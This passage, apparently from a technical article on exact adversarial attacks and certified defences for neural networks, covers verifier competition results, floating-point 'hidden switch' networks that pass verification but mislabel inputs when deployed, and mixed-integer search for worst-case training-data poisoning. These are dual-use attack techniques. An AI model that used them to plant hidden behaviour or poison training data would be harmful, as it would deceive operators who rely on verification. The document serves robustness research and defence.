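| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Fully connected networks on three datasets | 575,000 to 1.1 million | – | 180 | 14% | 71% | 16% |

The proposers chose the questions to be hard, so these percentages are not robust accuracies. For the two residual-network benchmarks, they removed images that plain CROWN could certify. For the transformers, they removed the easy proofs and the known adversarial examples. The share of undecided images would be smaller over a whole test set.

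The certified-training benchmark does come with figures for whole test sets. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, had run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit, and together these used about 35 days of computing without an answer. The share varied between networks. For two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255, the wider one had more timeouts:

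| Network | Test accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04 and 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28 and 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network may be more robust. Determining which is more robust would require a solver that finishes on the remaining images.

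### The largest networks

The largest network by parameter count with complete results in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within time limits averaging 20 minutes. Some of these properties let the attacker change only one pixel and others let every pixel change, so the result gives little information about robust accuracy on ordinary images.

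Other very large networks in the competition have few inputs. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its questions. In another, the networks generate images of a road and have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. Both leading tools solved 20 of its 21 questions. With few inputs, a solver can divide the input region into a manageable number of small pieces instead of splitting on ReLUs.

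The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how well solvers can handle a network, as the number of ReLUs was in the earlier MIPVerify experiments. Solvers left more questions undecided for the small vision transformers than for residual networks with about 50 times as many parameters. To make the same question harder, the ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs. The two leading tools still solved all 120 of its questions, but PyRAT solved only 94 and NNV 57.

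No tool completed a proof for the binary traffic-sign networks, whose weights are limited to −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 questions and left 9 undecided. An aerospace benchmark in the extended track, with 1.2 million input values, had only six questions, and the leading tools found a counterexample for each. This doesn't show that the tools could prove anything about networks with so many inputs.

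### The distance to language models

The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and label about 60 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, with an alternative that is easier to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many parameters as these transformers.

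Transformers are hard for exact solvers because of their size and because they contain functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. A solver can split a ReLU into two linear cases, but splitting the range of a smooth function only tightens the bounds, so the search may never settle an input whose true margin is zero.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids both difficulties. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate classifier with 128 ReLUs uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the classifier on every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. It doesn't check the language model. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A new paraphrase could land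 outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

An exact attack on a language model would have to find the smallest change to the text that causes a wrong answer, such as the fewest replaced tokens (words or word fragments). If the prompt has 100 tokens and the vocabulary 50,000, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token, and an attacker could test them all. There are about 12 trillion ways to replace two. The attacker would also have to define a wrong answer precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which is much harder for free text than for a label.

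### Complete, incomplete and statistical answers

The competition gives the same credit to every unrefuted claim that a network is robust, with or without a proof. SuperSimple is an incomplete verifier, so its claims are certificates. SobolBox instead samples inputs, improves the most promising ones and reports that the property holds if none of the resulting outputs violates the condition. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, meaning they may be false. This explains how SobolBox could have so many wrong answers in 2025.

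NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which uses samples to estimate how far outputs are likely to range. The method scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It may account for NNV's 190 claims on CIFAR-100, though Kaulen and colleagues don't say which method produced them. In 2026 NNV claimed 93 proofs on that benchmark and had no wrong answers in the regular track.

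Some incomplete methods also give both lower and upper bounds on d*. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call d* the maximal safe radius and describe one such method, a game on a grid of altered images. One player chooses a feature of the image and the other changes it, and both try to reach an adversarial example as close to the original as possible. An upper limit on how fast the network's output can change (a Lipschitz constant) then extends the conclusion from the grid to the images between its points. The bounds are valid if that limit is correct, but there may be a gap between them.

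None of the statistical methods can complete an exact attack. Even if 99.9 percent of nearby inputs keep their label, the other 0.1 percent may include an adversarial example at any distance.

### Tests with known answers

SAT ReLU is one of two benchmarks that test whether the solvers' answers are right. It turns 3SAT logic puzzles into networks, much as the hardness proofs do. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the correct answers are known. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 puzzles within a limit of about 100 seconds each, while CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14. The four tools' success doesn't conflict with the theorems about how solving time grows, because the puzzles have at most 100 variables, which is small for modern logic solvers.

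The other, SoundnessBench, uses networks with adversarial examples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of its 60 questions. On the rest, α,β-CROWN found 45 adversarial examples and gave one wrong answer, Vibecheck found 39 and gave no wrong answers, and NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers.

The count of wrong answers includes both false proofs and adversarial examples that failed the organisers' check. Agate, which finished last, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes many of them to a late bug in the code that writes out the examples. NeuralSAT had 86 wrong answers on safeNLP. Most of these were probably rejected examples too, because adding them to the 573 examples the organisers accepted gives 659, close to the 662 that the leading tools found. Rejected examples do little harm in an exact attack, because running the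 network on them reveals the error.

### How a proof over real numbers can fail

Nearly all verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the exact and floating-point networks are different mathematical objects, and that a proof about one need not hold for the other.

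The difference can come from a single sum. Take

s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

The exact value of s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. Single precision, a common format for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits, but 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴ and s becomes 0. Double precision has enough digits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1.

An attacker who supplies the network can use this as a hidden switch. Suppose the intended margin m(x) never exceeds 10, and the network computes

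m(x) − 100·(1 − s).

Over the real numbers the extra term is zero and the network behaves normally, so a verifier can correctly prove it robust around an image. In single precision, with the operations in the order above, the margin is at most −90 and the network mislabels every input that had the intended label. Szász and colleagues built more elaborate networks of this kind, which detect the precision or the order of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. They tested several well-known verifiers that correctly bound the real-number network, and all failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed one.

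The order of operations often varies even without an attacker, because graphics processors add numbers in parallel and the order can change between runs. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network adds 784. Szász and colleagues count a deployed network as robust only if every possible output gives the same label. They know of no verifier that guarantees this when the order is random, and argue that doing so takes much more computation than solving the usual problem.

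### Earlier attacks on verifiers

Szász and colleagues compare their work with two attacks from 2021. In one, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's integer-programming solver. In MIPVerify's formulation, the inequality y ≤ u·a makes a ReLU's output y zero when the 0/1 variable a is 0. As a hypothetical example, if the solver accepts 0.000001 as 0 and the bound u is 10 million, a ReLU that should be off can output 10. The solver may then report an adversarial example that doesn't exist. Rounding can also make the solver miss a real adversarial example. If a small term is lost beside a large one while the solver computes u, the solver may treat a ReLU as always off when it can be on, and so discard the region that contains the example.

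Jia and Rinard's attack exploits the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the two use different precision. Their own networks don't have this limitation, because the order of operations alone can trigger the hidden behaviour. Verifiers that use bound propagation instead of an integer-programming solver avoid the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited, but not the one that Szász and colleagues describe.

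### What a false answer does to an exact attack

If a solver wrongly reports an adversarial example, the attacker can catch the error by running the network on it and seeing that the label hasn't changed. But if the solver wrongly reports that none exists, running the network can reveal the error only by finding an example that the solver missed.

A single false "no" from the solver can make a binary search return the wrong answer. In the two-ReLU example network, d* is 0.4 and the search starts with limits of 0 and 0.9. Suppose the solver answers "no" wrongly at 0.45 and correctly after that. The search raises its lower limit to 0.45 and, after nine more calls, can stop with an example just beyond it, such as x = −0.4505. That example is genuine and passes every check, but the claim that nothing is closer is false. The mistake is discovered only if a later solver call or another attack happens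 to find a closer example.

The closest example is also unusually sensitive to rounding because it lies exactly where two labels tie, so a correct solver may return a point that the deployed network still labels correctly. A slightly larger change to the input is usually enough to change the label. In the example network, the margin falls by 5 for each unit of distance near x = −0.4, so an output error of 10⁻⁴, the tolerance in the 2026 competition, moves the boundary by only 0.00002.

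Rounding errors can also put the closest adversarial example much nearer than the solver's answer. Suppose a network's margin dips to 0.00005 at distance 0.1, recovers, and reaches zero at distance 0.4. Over the real numbers, the smallest adversarial distance d* is 0.4. But an error of 10⁻⁴ in the deployed network can turn the dip into an adversarial example, which reduces the smallest distance to 0.1. To rule this out, a solver would have to prove that the margin stays above the largest possible rounding error, which someone would have to bound for the hardware in question.

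### Outward rounding, runtime checks and proof certificates

Many verifiers already account for their own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. Computing s this way in single precision, in the original order, gives an interval of 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2 for the first sum and 0 to 2 for the result. The final interval contains both the exact value of 1 and the deployed value of 0.

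If the verifier uses double precision, or subtracts first, its interval contains only 1 and misses the deployed value. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval bounds always contain the real-number result, but are sure to contain the deployed result only if the verifier uses the deployed number format and knows an order of operations that gives the extreme values. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, may avoid this problem because its rounding errors have a known limit.

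Running the example that an attack returns on the deployed program, with the same hardware and settings, shows whether it is valid there. The 2026 competition does something similar with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which makes the verdicts reproducible. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't make validity independent of the implementation, so an example very close to the boundary may still be valid in one system and invalid in another.

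A proof certificate lets a much simpler program check the solver for errors. It records why the solver discarded each case. For the example network at radius 0.39, the certificate could consist of the two upper lines, P ≤ (49/78)(x + 0.39) and Q ≤ (19/78)(0.39 − x). The checker confirms that each line lies on or above its ReLU at both ends of the range and at the bend, then adds the lines and finds that the margin is at least 0.05. It can do this in exact fractions, without relying on any of the solver's calculations. If the solver branches, the certificate needs an entry for every discarded case, so it can grow as large as the search tree.

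Both competition reports name mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal, but neither year's rules required them. Even a correct proof would apply to the network as computed in real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying in full precision doesn't help unless the network also runs in full precision.

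## Why exact attacks and provable defences share their limits

Solvers face the same obstacles in attacking a network as in defending it because of how d*, the minimum adversarial distance, is defined. A valid certificate can exist for every distance below d* and for none above it, so d* is also the upper limit on the radius that can be certified for that input.

The costly half of an exact attack, the proof that nothing is closer, is therefore a certificate for the largest possible radius.

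### One program for both questions

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Kolter and Wong (2017) use one set of constraints for attack and defence. The constraints describe every output that a ReLU network can produce when each pixel changes by up to ε, with a 0/1 variable for each ReLU as in MIPVerify. For defence, ε is fixed and the solver minimises the margin of the current label over a rival. A positive minimum for every rival certifies that no allowed change alters the label. To find the closest adversarial example, the solver instead minimises ε while requiring the margin over some rival to be zero or less.

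In the two-ReLU example network, the lowest margin within ε of the starting point is the smaller of 0.9 − ε and 2 − 5ε.

| ε | Lowest margin within ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | certificate |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | certificate |
| 0.39 | 0.05 | certificate |
| 0.4 | 0 | adversarial example at x = −0.4 |

A provable defence only has to certify a network at the radius its designer chose. If that radius is 0.3 and the closest adversarial example is at distance d* = 0.4, even a loose bound is enough. An exact attack has to certify the network just below 0.4, which requires an almost perfectly tight bound. Anything that prevents a solver from certifying a network at small radii therefore also prevents an exact attack on it, but a method that easily certifies small radii may be useless for finding d*.

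Carlini and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that their method shares "the same key limitation of certified defenses", because its guarantees do not extend to larger datasets.

### The conditions they share

Exact attacks and provable defences both need a network that is small or built for verification. An exact solver can need exponential time on an ordinary network, and a fast relaxation usually gives bounds too loose to prove anything. Locus Lab, the research group behind Kolter and Wong's method, tested a relaxation on a toy problem with 12 points in the plane and a network with one layer of 100 ReLUs. The relaxation certified eight of the points. For three of the other four, the decision boundary crossed the permitted region, but the fourth was safe and should have been certified. On typical networks trained on real data, the group found the same relaxation far too loose to be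 useful, so it trains networks to make the bound tight. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that provable methods often work only on networks designed for them.

Both kinds of method usually need the network's weights, because the weights are the coefficients in the solver's equations. Testing the network on many inputs is not a substitute, because it can miss adversarial examples between the test points. In a network with one input, adding three ReLUs can make the margin negative between two neighbouring test points without changing it anywhere else. A defender normally has the weights, but an attacker may not. The 2019 guide tells researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

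The network also has to be a fixed function that a solver can encode. If a defence adds new random noise on each run, the same image can get different labels, so "the closest image with another label" has no definite meaning. An integer program can describe ReLUs exactly, but Kolter and Wong note that smooth functions such as sigmoids would require an approximation. Even an exact encoding normally assumes real-number arithmetic and leaves out the rounding errors of the deployed network.

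The results hold only for the inputs tested, because the solver's constraints describe a region around one input. The 2019 guide calls this a key limitation of provable methods and contrasts them with cryptographic algorithms, whose proofs don't depend on a list of examples. If a solver proves 66 percent of 200 randomly chosen test images robust, the share among all images from the same source is probably between 59 and 73 percent. But this estimate doesn't tell a user whether the next image is robust.

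Finally, both methods need the permitted changes expressed as constraints, which is easy for an L∞ limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certificates and security, that certificates for Lp distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of an image. A slight rotation can change many pixels by a large amount.

Even switching from one Lp distance to another weakens a guarantee. For an image with 784 pixels, an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/28, because changing every pixel by r/28 gives an L2 distance of r. On the 70-ReLU network in the GeoCert experiments, the mean d* was 1.555 under L2 and 0.191 under L∞. Converting the L2 mean would guarantee an L∞ radius of only 0.056, less than a third of the true mean L∞ distance.

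### What "closest" means for text

Lp distances are at least a convention for images, whereas text has no agreed distance. Even for images, Carlini and colleagues called the choice of distance a difficult question in 2017, and they used L∞ and L1 for consistency with earlier work.

Suppose a classifier reads "We loved the film" and an attacker may replace the last word. Turning "film" into "firm" takes one character edit and turning it into "movie" takes five, so "firm" is closer if we count character edits. The two tie if we count replaced words. If we compare meanings, "movie" is much closer, and "firm" may not belong in the comparison because the sentence is no longer about a film. An exact attack could return a different closest sentence under each measure, each with a valid proof.

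Cullen and colleagues mention certificates for sequence classifiers that use edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. This distance is precise, but a small edit can completely change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" is a single edit, and a classifier should change its answer afterwards. Distances between the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into would suit a solver better, but the point it finds may not correspond to any sentence, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

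In malware detection, according to the 2019 guide, the altered program has to keep its harmful behaviour while evading the detector, and the change may not need to be small. A solver would then need a constraint for "still works as malware", which is much harder to write down than a limit on pixel values. A certified defence for text or malware also has to define which changes an attacker may make before it can guarantee anything.

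### Counter-Attack: a defence made from an exact attack

An exact attack supplies certificates, so a defender can run one on every input as it arrives, not only on a test set chosen in advance. Kolter and Wong described this check in 2017, and Marro and Lombardi developed it as Counter-Attack. It flags any input that has an adversarial example within ε and returns the network's label for the rest. The system rejects a flagged input or passes it to a slower, more reliable judge, such as a person.

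The guarantee holds because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, no more than ε away, and the network gives x′ a different label. Then x is an adversarial example for x′ within distance ε, so the exact attack finds one and the system flags x′. No attack of size ε or less can therefore make the system return a changed label. This is true for any network and any attacker, even one who knows exactly how the system works.

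In the two-ReLU network with ε = 0.3, the input x = 0 passes because its closest adversarial example is 0.4 away. An attacker who moves it to −0.5 changes the label, but the system flags the result because the boundary at −0.4 is only 0.1 away. The attacker has to go beyond −0.7 before the altered input passes with the wrong label. On the other side, the label changes at 0.9, and the system flags every input past that point because inputs stop at 1.

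The required move of 0.7 equals d* + ε, which is a lower bound for any network with real-valued inputs. Every point closer to x than d* has the original label, and every point within ε of an unflagged x′ has the wrong one. If x′ were closer to x than d* + ε, some point on the line between them would have both labels, which is impossible.

Attacking Counter-Attack beyond its radius is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so if the standard conjectures hold, it is harder in the worst case than running the defence. An ordinary attacker has to find an x′ with the wrong label, which is easy to check. Here every input within ε of x′ must also have that wrong label, so even checking one candidate requires a certificate. Robust training is so hard because the defender's choice must withstand every possible reply, and here the attacker's choice must do the same.

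Marro and Lombardi point out that the result concerns the worst case, and that fooling the system should be easy in practice if the attacker's budget is far larger than ε. In the example, an attacker who can move the input by 0.8 needs almost no search.

This requires the defender to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, discussed earlier, Counter-Attack would flag about half of the unaltered images or more at an L∞ distance of 0.05, and the exact solver could not decide many of the others within an hour each. Kolter and Wong had warned that a typically trained network would probably flag most inputs. Counter-Attack therefore works best on networks that already have a training-time defence, as Marro and Lombardi recommend.

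Replacing the exact attack with a heuristic one makes the system fast but removes the guarantee, because the heuristic may miss an adversarial example. A fast certificate keeps the guarantee but may also flag robust inputs. A defender can run both and send only the unresolved inputs to the exact solver.

A returned label can still be wrong because, as Cullen and colleagues stress, an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. In the example, the altered input −0.9 gets a certificate for the wrong label at any radius below 0.5. Counter-Attack's guarantee assumes that the attacker can't move an input by more than ε, and no calculation on the altered input can confirm that.

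### Testing a defence on a small network

Exact attacks also work on networks not trained for certification, so a researcher can apply any defence to a small network and measure d*. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2017 that a defence that would fail on a large dataset would probably fail on a small one too, and the exact attack would expose it. Defences that pass can then be used on large networks with more confidence, even though the proof doesn't extend to those networks.

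The weak point is the assumption that defences which fail at scale also fail on small problems. This is plausible for many defences, but exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network sees it. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and an attacker has to change a pixel of 0.05 by 0.45 before its rounded value changes. An exact attack on MNIST would correctly find that d* had grown. But many values in a colour photograph lie near one half, where a change of 0.01 is enough to flip a value of 0.49, so it would be wrong to conclude from the MNIST result that the defence also works on photographs.

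A defence can also fail on a small network and work on a large one. The 2017 paper cites earlier work in which adversarial training was effective for networks with enough capacity, but the network it tested had only 72 ReLUs.

The test is more informative when a defence has merely disabled a heuristic attack, because researchers then know to look for the same fault in larger networks. Adversarial training passed, increasing the mean d* 4.2-fold on the pairs that could be compared. Later results are consistent with this, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still keep much of their accuracy under strong attacks. But this later evidence comes from failed attacks, which is the kind of evidence the small-network test was meant to improve on. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee the defence works at larger scale.

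### Certificates for large networks

Some provable defences escape the limit on size by giving up exactness. The best known is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. It treats the network as a black box (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) and needs only the labels the network gives the noisy copies, so the network can have any size or design.

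If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. With 0.99 and 0.01 it is 1.16.

The probabilities are estimated by sampling, which limits the certified radius however robust the classifier is. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.9993. If p₂ is the remainder, the certified radius is 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise it to 1.9.

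The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and gives no information about d* for the original network. Even for the smoothed classifier, r may be well below the minimum distance. An exact solver can't compute that distance, because the smoothed classifier's answer depends on an average over infinitely many noisy inputs, which no solver described here can encode.

Sampling also takes many runs of the network for every image, though Cullen and colleagues note that these can run in parallel. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method estimates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around the image, so, unlike sampling, it presumably needs access to the weights.

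*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) obtains certificates without sampling, using a Lipschitz constant K, the limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is m, every input closer than m/K gets the same label. In the two-ReLU network, the margin is 0.9 and changes by at most 5 per unit of x, so the certified distance is 0.18, less than half of d*. The usual way to find K for a deep network is to multiply the limits for its layers, which tends to make K much too large. Even in the two-ReLU network, the product is 7.2, which reduces the certified distance to 0.125.

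Hu and colleagues avoid this looseness by building the network almost entirely from operations that preserve L2 lengths, such as rotations of the data and sideways shifts of image features. Each layer's limit is then 1, and so is the product of the limits. Their largest model has two billion parameters. On ImageNet it labelled 41.0 percent of unaltered images correctly and had certificates for 22.4 percent at an L2 radius of 1, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier model of this type. A model trained for a radius of 36/255 labelled 57.0 percent correctly and had certificates for 41.2 percent.

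So a provable defence no longer has to be small, but this one has to be built for certification from the start. The certified radii are also small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over all the values is about a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, and a change of 1 is about two thirds of a step. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can alter each of them much more. The method also doesn't find the closest adversarial example, since m/K is still only a lower bound on d*.

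### What an attacker needs

Real attackers have little use for proof that an adversarial example is the closest one, which is the computationally demanding half of an exact attack. Cullen and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one working adversarial example, while a defender ideally has to stop all of them. If the budget is 0.45 in the two-ReLU network, the attacker can stop as soon as a solver or a lucky gradient search returns x = −0.4, without the further solver calls needed to prove that nothing is closer.

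The shared limits mostly affect people who want guarantees, such as defenders and researchers who evaluate defences, because an attacker can use heuristics on networks far beyond the reach of any solver. Counter-Attack is an exception, because an attacker can get past it only with an altered input whose whole neighbourhood has the wrong label.

### Exact certificates against poisoned training data

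The link between optimum and certificate also holds for data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the altered data, every step of training and the final test into a single mixed-integer program. A 0/1 variable for each training example records whether the attacker changed it, and a constraint limits how many examples can be changed. The solver then looks for the changes that do the most damage, for example by maximising the number of test errors.

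Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any upper bound it proves on the damage is a certificate. When the attack's damage equals the bound, the attack is provably the worst possible. This differs slightly from finding a closest example, because the budget is fixed and the solver maximises the damage. Solving the program for one altered example, then two, and so on until the damage reaches a chosen level would give the smallest number of altered examples needed, which is the counterpart of d*.

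Training is harder to encode than a finished network. After the first step, the weights depend on the altered data, and the next step multiplies those unknown weights by more data that the attacker may have altered, so the program contains products of unknowns, which linear constraints can't express.

Sosnin and colleagues could solve the problem only at a very small scale, with models that have a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 points in two interleaved half-moon shapes, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With more than five flips, the solver still gave a valid certificate, but it didn't establish whether a worse attack existed than the one it had found.

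On a medical dataset with 320 training examples, the solver found the best way to disrupt training by altering 50 of the labels within a fixed limit. The model's training error then swung up and down instead of settling.

Earlier certification methods, which relax each training step separately, could guarantee only 0 percent test accuracy in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to their datasets being smaller than those the earlier methods were developed for. The exact method's guarantee assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training data, so retraining the model with a different random seed would require a new proof.
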